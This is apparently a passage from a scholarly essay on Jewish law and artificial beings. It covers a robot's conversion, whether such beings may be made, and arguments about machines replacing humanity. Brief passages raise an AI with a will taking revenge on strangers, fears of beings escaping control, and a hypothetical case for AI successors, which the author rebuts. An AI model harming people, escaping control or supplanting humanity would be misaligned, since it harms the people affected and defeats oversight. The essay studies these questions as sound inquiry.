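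Vigoda uses "progenitor" to describe the maker's relation to the machine's inventions, but this does not make Thaler the father of DABUS. Vigoda treats the machine much like a flock, whose lambs belong to its owner.

Grossman uses the comparison with servants in almost the opposite way. In the Mishnah (Yadayim 4:7), the Sadducees, a rival sect, complain that the Pharisees make a man pay for damage done by his ox but not by his slave. The Pharisees reply that a slave has a mind and, if his master annoyed him, could burn a stranger's grain to make the master pay. Grossman argues that the owner of a true artificial intelligence could claim the same exemption, because the AI might take the same revenge. He worries that if nobody has to pay, nobody will have a reason to make such systems safe, and he notes that rabbis have sometimes imposed new liabilities to keep public order.

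Vigoda was judging a system that did what its maker had set it to do, while Grossman imagines one with a will, so both views can be right. Jewish law could treat someone as both property and a person, as it did the slave in the Mishnah, so a company's ownership of a robot would not settle whether the robot is a person.

### A robot asks to convert

Suppose a conscious robot asks a rabbinic court to let it become a Jew. No court has had such a candidate, and what follows applies the rules for human converts to this case.

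The judges would first have to decide whether the robot is the kind of being that can convert. If they followed Ashkenazi or Nevins, they would send it away. If they accepted Rosenfeld's inference, it would presumably be a non-Jew like any other candidate. Gershon Hanokh Leiner holds that a fully sentient made man is his maker's offspring and counts towards the minyan, so a robot that met his standard would already be Jewish and would not need to convert. Navon's robot is a person but not a human being, and it does not descend from Noah, so it falls outside the usual division of humanity into Israel and the Noahides. Perlow says that an organism without a Jewish mother can't be Jewish, but she does not discuss conversion, which allows people without Jewish mothers to become Jewish.

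The robot's lack of a family would not be an obstacle in itself. In Resh Lakish's view, a human convert loses his ties to earlier relatives, and the robot never had any.

The court would then ask why the robot wants to join a suffering people. Any program trained on the Talmud could give the humble answer that Yevamot 47 expects. A human candidate may have rehearsed the answer too, but the judges can assume they are facing somebody who might mean it. In this case the robot does mean it, but the court has no way to find out. Jones and Bergen's judges found GPT-4.5 convincing as a human after the researchers told it what sort of person to be.

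Next the robot must accept the commandments, which it can hardly do if it is unable to refuse them. Scribe Quarterly's *On One Foot* (2025) reprints a passage in which Nevins says that present machines can't set independent goals or reject orders within their operating limits. He thinks that punishing such a machine would be as absurd as punishing a courtyard for "stealing" a goat. If an engineer had built the robot so that it could only say yes, the decision to accept would be the engineer's. Yet parents also shape what their children want, and courts convert children who are too young to understand. The Talmud (Ketubot 11a) allows these children to reject the conversion when they grow up. A court might ask for something similar from a robot, such as evidence that it had refused other things its makers wanted.

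Gersonides, a fourteenth-century French philosopher, provides some support for the robot's case. In Grossman's account, he held that free choice is inseparable from intelligence, and that the heavenly intelligences that move the stars have free choice but always choose the good because nothing in them inclines them to do otherwise. Grossman infers that a true artificial general intelligence would have free will, though he can't tell whether it would also have human urges. If it had none, the robot could accept the commandments sincerely and never be tempted to break one.

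That might count against it. The Talmud (Shabbat 88b–89a) tells how the angels objected when Moses came to heaven for the Torah. Moses asked them whether they had a father and mother to honour, whether they did any work that they needed to rest from, and whether they felt jealousy or an evil inclination, and they conceded. On this account the Torah is for beings with parents, work and bad impulses. The robot works, but it has no parents, and its impulses would depend on how its engineers had built it. The story is aggadah and can't decide a case, but it is the closest the Talmud comes to debating whether beings without bodies should receive the commandments.

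Circumcision would be a smaller obstacle to a robot's conversion than it seems. Women convert without it. Men need it, but the *Shulchan Aruch* (Yoreh De'ah 268:1) rules that a man who has lost the organ can convert by immersion alone, while a robot has never had flesh to circumcise. The judges would also have to decide whether the robot was male or female, since many duties depend on that, and nobody has suggested how.

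Immersion for conversion requires water to touch the whole body with nothing in between. If the robot's body is its outer shell, it can walk into the pool. If its body is the circuitry, the shell is a barrier, and water reaching the circuitry would probably destroy the robot. If its mind runs on a server in another country, the judges would be immersing only a remotely controlled machine. Rosenfeld asks a related question in *Human Identity* about where in the body a human being's identity lies. Jewish law already requires the immersion of metal pots and pans bought from non-Jews, so the court would need to explain how the robot's immersion was different.

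The deepest difficulty is whether God's commandments could bind the robot even if it did everything correctly. Tzadok ha-Kohen thought they could not bind a golem, because it has no soul to reward or punish. Nevins thinks that fulfilling a commandment requires compassion, gratitude, wonder and reverence. A conscious robot might have these, so his objection to it is weaker than Tzadok's. A robot's inability to eat unleavened bread or fast on Yom Kippur wouldn't matter much, because no Jew can keep all 613 commandments. Some apply only to priests and others only to kings.

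Navon (2023), in *The Moral Status of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Yosef Engel, a rabbi in Krakow who died in 1919, thought people should treat a being made with *Sefer Yetzirah* as a "Canaanite slave", the legal term for a non-Jew whom a Jew owns. In traditional law, such a slave undergoes circumcision and immersion and must keep the commandments that bind women. If his master frees him, he becomes a full Jew. Taken literally, Engel's category would mean that commandments can bind a made being and that its owner could begin to make it a Jew by freeing it. Navon applies the category only to machines without minds, as a guide to treating them decently without mistaking them for friends, and argues against applying it to conscious ones.

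A court that remained unsure would have little reason to convert the robot. Jewish law does not require anyone to convert, and the judges could tell the robot to keep the laws of Noah instead. If they converted it and later doubted the result, strict rulings would again leave it worse off both ways. It would have to keep the Sabbath but could not count as the tenth person in a prayer quorum. A valid conversion is permanent, so if the manufacturer later wiped the robot's memory, he would be doing it to a Jew.

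The robot might also copy itself. The child of a woman who has converted is a Jew by birth, but a copy has no mother, so it would presumably need its own conversion before three judges. Rava says in Yevamot 102a that a convert may judge a fellow convert. If that covers courts of conversion, and if a robot could be a judge, three converted robots could convert a fourth. Robots could then continue the line without anyone born a Jew, though a court of human beings would have had to convert the first three.

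## May artificial beings be made, and may they replace humanity?

A line of robots that converted one another would need somebody to build the first one. Jewish law could allow building it and still forbid handing the earth over to robots, just as a couple may have a child without gaining the right to evict the grandparents. Rabbis who discuss making artificial beings argue about sorcery, mixed species and the man Rava created, while writers on replacement argue mainly about the image of God.

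### Natural science and sorcery

Shortly after the story of Rava's man, Abaye sorts sorcery into three classes (Sanhedrin 67b). Real sorcery carries the death penalty. Illusion is forbidden but does not carry that penalty. What Hanina and Oshaya did with their weekly calf is allowed from the outset, though the Talmud does not clearly explain why. Menachem Meiri, a Provençal Talmudist born in the thirteenth century, thought the two rabbis worked by natural means. In Grossman's translation, he writes that "anything that is natural is not in the category of sorcery". He applies this even to making living things without sexual reproduction, which he says the books of natural science do not consider impossible.

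Asher Weiss argues that science cannot make living things, though he accepts that the rabbis of the Talmud did so by mystical means. He relies on Nachmanides' explanation of the plague of gnats in Egypt, which says that Pharaoh's magicians could bring up frogs because the river already had frogs in it, but turning dust into gnats would have been an act of creation, which only God can perform. Weiss also cites the remark in *Genesis Rabbah* that everybody in the world together could not bring a mosquito to life.

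Grossman finds none of this compelling. Charles Chavel, who translated Nachmanides, instead read the same passage to mean that the magicians failed only because God stopped them. Even if Weiss is right about Nachmanides, Meiri, a rationalist in the tradition of Maimonides, had no reason to follow a Kabbalist on the limits of science. Grossman also doubts that a single midrash can establish a doctrine.

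Weiss's objection would make an attempt futile, not unlawful. Meiri's permission is also narrow. It means that natural methods are not sorcery, but some other rule might still forbid a particular creation, and he does not mention making people.

### Mixed species

One possible source for a rule against making artificial beings is Leviticus 19:19, which bans crossbreeding animals, sowing mixed seed and wearing cloth of mixed fibres. Rashi thought people could not discover a reason for these laws. Nachmanides reasoned that God gave every species its own qualities and the power to reproduce for as long as the world lasts, so anyone who mixes two species acts as though God had left the world unfinished and needed help making new kinds of creature. By that reasoning, inventing a new kind of thinking being seems much worse than crossbreeding animals.

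Bleich accepts that Nachmanides may have explained the bans correctly, but denies that the explanation creates new ones. If it did, most genetic engineering would be unlawful, including the engineering of bacteria that clean up oil spills or make insulin for diabetics. The Torah forbids wearing wool with linen, but nobody has suggested that synthetic fibres break the spirit of the law.

Bleich thinks the rabbinic sources mostly encourage people to change nature. In one midrash God says "Enough!" to his universe, and Jonathan Eibeschutz, an eighteenth-century rabbi, took this to mean that God stopped creation early so that people could finish it. Had creation continued, wheat might have grown into loaves, but instead people grind it, knead the dough and bake. Bleich concludes that people may do whatever the Torah does not forbid, provided they harm nobody and use good sense.

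He says that the rabbis praise human creativity, at least where it does not produce "novel species". Avraham Steinberg and John Loike do not share this reservation. They call the ban on mixing a decree of the King, which people obey without reasoning from it to other cases, so they would not extend it even where a new species might result. On their view, the verse does not apply to a robot, which has no parents of any species.

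Yuval Cherlow takes Nachmanides' reasoning as ethical advice. He writes that people may achieve a great deal but should stay within the framework in which God created them and not become creators themselves. But he also reports that most rabbis who write about research start from the position that it has no limits unless someone can unambiguously identify the harm it will do.

That standard suits a powerful artificial being much less well than it suits a drug, whose harms usually show up while there is still time to withdraw it. Elijah of Chelm did not know that his golem was dangerous until it had grown, and Tzadok's advice to unmake such a being as soon as it has served its purpose works only if the maker still can. Bleich's conditions are more demanding and could rule out a project that no verse forbids, because a prudent person considers harms that nobody can yet prove.

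### Navon's ban

In 2023 Mois Navon argued for a much firmer limit. He asks whether anyone should make a humanoid with a mind, even if nobody means to use it as a servant. Some people hope such beings would give infertile couples a child or lonely people a friend. Others fear people would mistreat them as an alien species, or that they would compete with people for resources and escape control. Navon thinks nobody can confidently weigh consequences this large, so he looks for a precedent.

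Navon grades golems by how conscious they are. The golem that Moses Cordovero describes moves but experiences nothing. Most golems in the mystical texts have an animal's soul, which he identifies with first-order consciousness, the kind a dog has when it thinks about a bone. Only the man whom Jeremiah and Ben Sira made has a human soul, or second-order consciousness. He can think about his own thoughts and put them into words, and he uses this ability to rebuke his makers. Klimowicz (2025), in *Człowiek a technologia w ujęciu wybranych współczesnych myślicieli żydowskich*, a study of two contemporary Jewish thinkers, calls Navon's easy move from "soul" to "mind" controversial.

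Navon does not rest his ban on the tale of Jeremiah, though it seems to be the obvious precedent. The tale belongs to the mystical literature, which carries less weight than the Talmud. The danger in it is that people will desert God for the new makers, and Navon remarks that faith has already collapsed widely without golems. Bleich made a similar point in 1998 in discussing human cloning. He thought it unlikely that anyone today would worship the maker of a man. He noted that the concern is absent from the authoritative legal sources, and in his view the tale creates no prohibition.

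Navon relies instead on Rava's man. The medieval jurist Asher ben Yehiel held that anything in the Talmud has legal status. Navon reads the story as an experiment that was bound to fail, because Rava's claim was about people without sin and, according to Ecclesiastes 7:20, there are none. He thinks the Talmud's editors kept the story to put an end to the idea that people can make a being with a human soul. On his reading, Zeira speaks to the man only to find out whether destroying him would be murder. If the man had answered, Zeira would have had to let him live and would have been furious with Rava.

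Navon then notes that the Talmud expressly permits making the calf, in Abaye's list, but never expressly permits making the man. Under a rabbinic principle, a great teacher's actions can set a legal precedent, and Zeira returned the man to dust. Navon concludes that nobody may make a sentient being in human form, whether its mind is like a dog's or a person's. Because no reliable test for consciousness exists, he would ban even the attempt to make such a robot. He thinks the ban should also apply to non-Jews, since nothing in what Zeira did depends on being Jewish.

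### Whose action is the precedent?

Bleich reads the same page in nearly the opposite way. He thinks Zeira objected to the man's defects, not to the attempt to make him. Rava states his opening claim matter-of-factly, and nobody in the passage hints that the righteous should not use such a power.

Navon's use of precedent could also support making artificial beings, because Rava was a great teacher too, and he made the man. Navon answers that Rava's example does not prevail, since the man is gone and Rava never brings him back. He contrasts this with a story in Megillah 7b in which, he says, Rava kills Zeira at a feast and revives him the next day. But the usual printed text of that story names Rabbah, an older rabbi, and if it is right, the contrast disappears. In any case, destroying an artificial being does not establish that nobody may make one.

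The contrast with the calf is better evidence, though it doesn't prove much. Abaye needed an example of a permitted act that looked like sorcery. The calf that two rabbis created and ate every week gave him one, so he had no need to mention the man.

The ban would also have odd boundaries. Navon allows making an animal that feels, because of the calf, but forbids making a feeling creature that looks human. A program with no body that felt as much as a dog does would seem to fall under neither rule. Navon plainly wants to forbid a mind like a person's in any material, but by his own account people cannot make one, so that part of the ban would prevent nothing. His best argument may be that a builder who cannot tell whether his machine has a mind cannot know whether switching it off is murder. That is a reason not to start, whatever Zeira meant.

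### Making as imitation of God

Norman Lamm, an Orthodox rabbi who later led Yeshiva University, was far more welcoming. In a long 1965 essay on the religious implications of extraterrestrial life, he also considered what it would mean if scientists made life in a laboratory. Hollander quotes his answer at length in *Rabbi Lamm, Aliens, and Imitating God in the Age of AI*. Lamm argued that Genesis shows God as a creator and that people should imitate him, so scientists who made life would be doing this "in an unparalleled manner". For Lamm, the duty to settle the world includes using human creativity for its good.

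Hollander extends this to conscious AI. If a machine developed consciousness, he suggests, making it might be no different from having children who bear the image of God. He finds support in an argument by Steven Gotlib, another rabbi. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how a system combines information, not on what it is made of. Jewish mystics taught that God fills all worlds. If both are right, Gotlib argues, everything has the capacity for consciousness because God is in everything.

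But by this argument a brick would also bear God's image, since God fills it too, and nobody thinks it does. Hollander admits that his impressions of today's systems may be an illusion like the one people had with the program ELIZA. He mentions Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages and have founded religions, and grants that the agents may only be copying what people do online. Lamm thought that people know intuitively that they differ from computers, but Hollander wonders whether Lamm would still be so sure.

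Lamm's praise was conditional. Making life would be a spiritual achievement if it led people to relieve misery and reflect on their obligations, but "presumptuous and diabolical" if it made them arrogant and they ended by destroying all life on the planet. So even the most favorable view of making living things does not permit replacing those that already exist.

### Schiff's duty to increase the image

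Some people in AI favour replacing humanity. Hollander reports that Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for computing, wants AI systems to succeed human beings as the dominant species.

In *Valuing humanity, Judaism must reject transhumanism* (Schiff, 2023), an extract from his book on Judaism in the digital age, the rabbi and ethicist Danny Schiff grants that the next link in the chain of evolution might be wiser and less destructive than people are. He observes that few people miss the Neanderthals and asks, before giving his answer, why we should insist on keeping human beings.

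Schiff answers that Jews have a duty to "expand the Divine image in the world, not to lessen it". Only human beings carry that image, so humanity must survive. He thinks machines will never acquire it, however clever they become, because the gap between convincing human-like qualities and being human is almost certainly unbridgeable. According to Klimowicz, who compares him with Navon, Schiff thinks the image consists of creativity, free will, self-awareness and responsibility. Language used to be a good sign of these qualities, but now that people talk with machines every day, Schiff points instead to the creative use of language, as when Adam names the animals without God telling him how.

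Suppose a maker disagrees about the facts and says that his machine is creative, free, self-aware and responsible, and therefore bears the image. Schiff's duty would then work in his favour. He could manufacture ten billion bearers of the image in the time it takes to raise one child, and even if they needed the land that people live on, the total number of bearers would still go up.

Schiff also argues that even if a machine had every important human quality, people would not be expendable, because they are unique intelligent beings with a view of the universe that nobody else has. That is true, but a few thousand people on an island could preserve the human view, and the machine would presumably have a view of its own. So this argument shows only that some people should remain, which is much less than Schiff wants.

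According to Mishnah Sanhedrin 4:5, whoever destroys one life has, as it were, destroyed an entire world, and whoever saves one has saved a world. If each person is a whole world, a maker cannot make up for the loss of one by making another. The same passage compares God with a man who mints coins that all look alike, whereas God stamps everyone with Adam's seal and no two people are the same. A factory that produced identical copies of one mind would be more like the man minting coins, though the copies might become different once they had lives of their own.

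Jewish law also has a case that resembles the maker's calculation. The Israeli computer scientist Moshe Koppel, writing in Mosaic, describes Avraham Yeshayah Karelitz's discussion of a missile that is about to kill several people but could be diverted to kill only one. Karelitz compared this with a case in the Jerusalem Talmud, where a group might save itself by handing over an innocent person. He suggested that diverting the missile is a good act with a bad effect, while handing over the victim is a bad act with a good effect. Getting rid of people to make room for better beings would be an act of the second kind, even if the maker were right that they were better, and nobody would have been in danger to begin with.

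The maker would have a stronger position if he killed no one. He might instead encourage people to stop having children and leave their cities to the machines. The Mishnah protects lives that already exist, so to object, Schiff would need the commandment to procreate or Rabbi Jacob's remark that a man without children diminishes the image of God. The maker would reply that his machines more than make up for the loss. He would then have to show that a thing he built can stand in for a descendant, and the jurists who discussed clones and golems give him very little help with that. The commandment may not bind non-Jews, so in their case Schiff would have to rely only on his duty to increase the image of God, which the maker claims to fulfil.

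### Worth is not a share of something

People often conclude that human beings will matter less if machines surpass them. Lamm addressed this concern when he wrote about extraterrestrials, and *Science, Theology, and the Purpose of Creation* (Shatz, 2021) sets out his reasoning. Jews had long believed that angels, or in Maimonides' case intellects without bodies, were far superior to people, yet they still believed that people had worth. A God who can look after ten billion human beings can look after many times that number of other creatures without neglecting anybody.

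In the passages Hollander quotes, Lamm says that the biblical doctrine does not require the image of God to be unique to human beings, whether it consists in reason, free will or creative power. He says it depends on being able to "enter into a dialogue with the Creator", and he would include any free and rational species that thinks of God and yearns for him.

In a review of the book in which the essay reappeared, Wyschogrod complained that applying all of Jewish law and philosophy to such a fantasy was "not quite serious". Shatz replies that fantastic cases are a good way to find the limits of a principle, and that rabbis facing new fertility treatments have drawn on some very strange cases in the Talmud, such as that of the woman in the bath.

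Lamm's point refutes the claim that people lose their value when something more intelligent arrives. It also leaves intact any worth a machine has, since human worth does not reduce it. But it does not ensure that people survive. Angels do not need electricity or farmland, and an artificial being that did could crowd people out while sincerely agreeing that they were as valuable as ever.

Artificial beings that could reason might have duties too. The Jewish Link suggests that a golem or an AI without a soul may still be bound by the Noahide laws. It relies on Nissim Gaon, an eleventh-century scholar in Tunisia, who held that reason alone obliges people to keep some laws, such as the bans on murder and theft. On that view, reasoning machines that killed people to replace them would be committing murder.

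### The strongest case for a successor

None of the Jewish writers above defends replacing humanity, but someone could build a case for it from the more open ones. Maimonides denied that the universe exists for the sake of human beings, and Lamm allowed that other creatures could bear the image of God. Shatz considers the argument that the laws of physics are so finely tuned for life that somebody must have designed them. He suggests that, if more impressive beings turned out to exist, the designer's aim may have been "intelligent, morally and spiritually accomplished beings, whether human or non-human". Hollander thinks that conscious machines might be like children. A defender of replacement could add that parents hope their children will surpass them, and that nobody considers it a tragedy when children inherit from their parents. The defender could then argue that if God wanted creatures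 who would know him and act well, and machines could do both for longer and in places where people cannot live, humanity would have done its job once it had made them.

The analogy with parents is the weakest part of the argument, because children continue their family, whereas successors that replaced humanity would end it. The idea that humanity has a job to finish is more interesting. Maimonides is its best opponent, although he seems to support it. According to Lamm, he thought that things exist for their own sake, because God willed them to exist. If so, people are not a means of producing better beings, and they do not become surplus when better beings appear. Lamm says that man fulfils God's will just by existing, and that "whatever detracts from man's existence frustrates the purpose and will of the Creator".

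Lamm says that every other kind of creature fulfils God's will in the same way. The principle would therefore count against wiping out a species of mosquito, which many people would gladly do, so it may be a strong reason but not an absolute one. But a defender of succession must claim that human beings, unlike mosquitoes, have a purpose that something else can take over completely.

Hollander does not accept the replacement of humanity either. He wants human flourishing to guide the use of AI, even if that means giving up some of its benefits. He also fears that people who make beings in God's image may damage that image in themselves.

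### Altered people

Human beings might also be replaced by their own descendants, if those descendants changed enough. Schiff opposes this for the same reason he opposes machine successors. He accepts artificial skin, blood and organs that restore normal abilities, but he thinks that linking brains to computers or giving people physical powers no one has ever had could produce something that is no longer human. He thinks people are meant to be vulnerable. According to Klimowicz, Schiff values weakness as a source of sympathy, forgetting as part of a person's identity, and death as necessary for society to change, as when the Israelites who had been slaves had to die in the wilderness before their children could enter the land.

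A defender of altering humans could draw on good Jewish sources. If God left creation for people to finish, the human body may not be an exception. Bleich cites a Talmudic promise that in the time to come the Land of Israel will grow cakes and linen garments, which would spare people their labour, and Isaiah 25:8 says that God will destroy death forever. Jewish tradition does not seem to expect people to remain frail forever. Schiff could reply that God will bring this about, and that people who try to do it first are building another Tower of Babel. He would still have to explain why replacing a worn-out heart is different, and as Klimowicz observes, the line between correcting a body and vainly improving it is very thin.

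Altered people would also pass most of the legal tests that robots fail. Their mothers would bear them, and a Jewish woman's son would be a Jew even with an implant in his brain. Eleazar Fleckeles refused to let a baby's deformed face count against his humanity, and it would be strange to let an implant count against someone's. For the people of Israel, then, the danger would come if altered people lived forever and stopped having children. Jonas, who was concerned for "genuine human life", would have worried much earlier.

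### Bor and Koppel

The British writer Harris Bor objects to a different future, in which humans merge with machines instead of being replaced by them. His article *When machines outsmart humans* (The Jewish Chronicle, 2021) discusses the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects the distinction between human and machine to vanish and intelligence to spread from the earth until it fills the universe. Bor recognises the appeal of this, and Jewish mystics also taught that no place is free of God. But in Jewish tradition God is distinct from human beings, who exist in relationship with him and with each other, and a single mind would have nobody to relate to. This is a good argument against Kurzweil's universe, but it has no force against a population of separate machines who quarrelled, prayed and fell in love, because they would keep the distinctions Bor cares about.

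Koppel thought in 2024 that destruction by a super-intelligent AI was possible but that "sci-fi nerds" should not dominate the discussion, since unemployment and loss of purpose were more realistic dangers. When androids arrive that are human in some ways and not in others, he would start by deciding what people owe them and what they can be held responsible for, rather than by defining consciousness or humanity. The theology would emerge from those decisions, as he thinks it always has in Judaism. This is a sensible way to decide how to treat a robot, because a court can correct its early mistakes, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to let robots take over, since there might be no court left afterwards to correct a mistake.

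Schiff's remarks about work are more helpful. He fears that once machines outdo people, we will start to see others as "useless" and judge lives by strength or output, as harsher societies did. Koppel points to the study halls where adults already spend most of their time studying Talmud with a partner, for no economic return, and suggests that they may turn out to have been ahead of their time. He runs a laboratory that builds AI tools for rabbinic texts, and expects such tools to answer most routine questions of Jewish law within a few years. But he warns that if the study of Torah has value in itself, people who hand it over to a machine lose more than they gain, however good the answers are.
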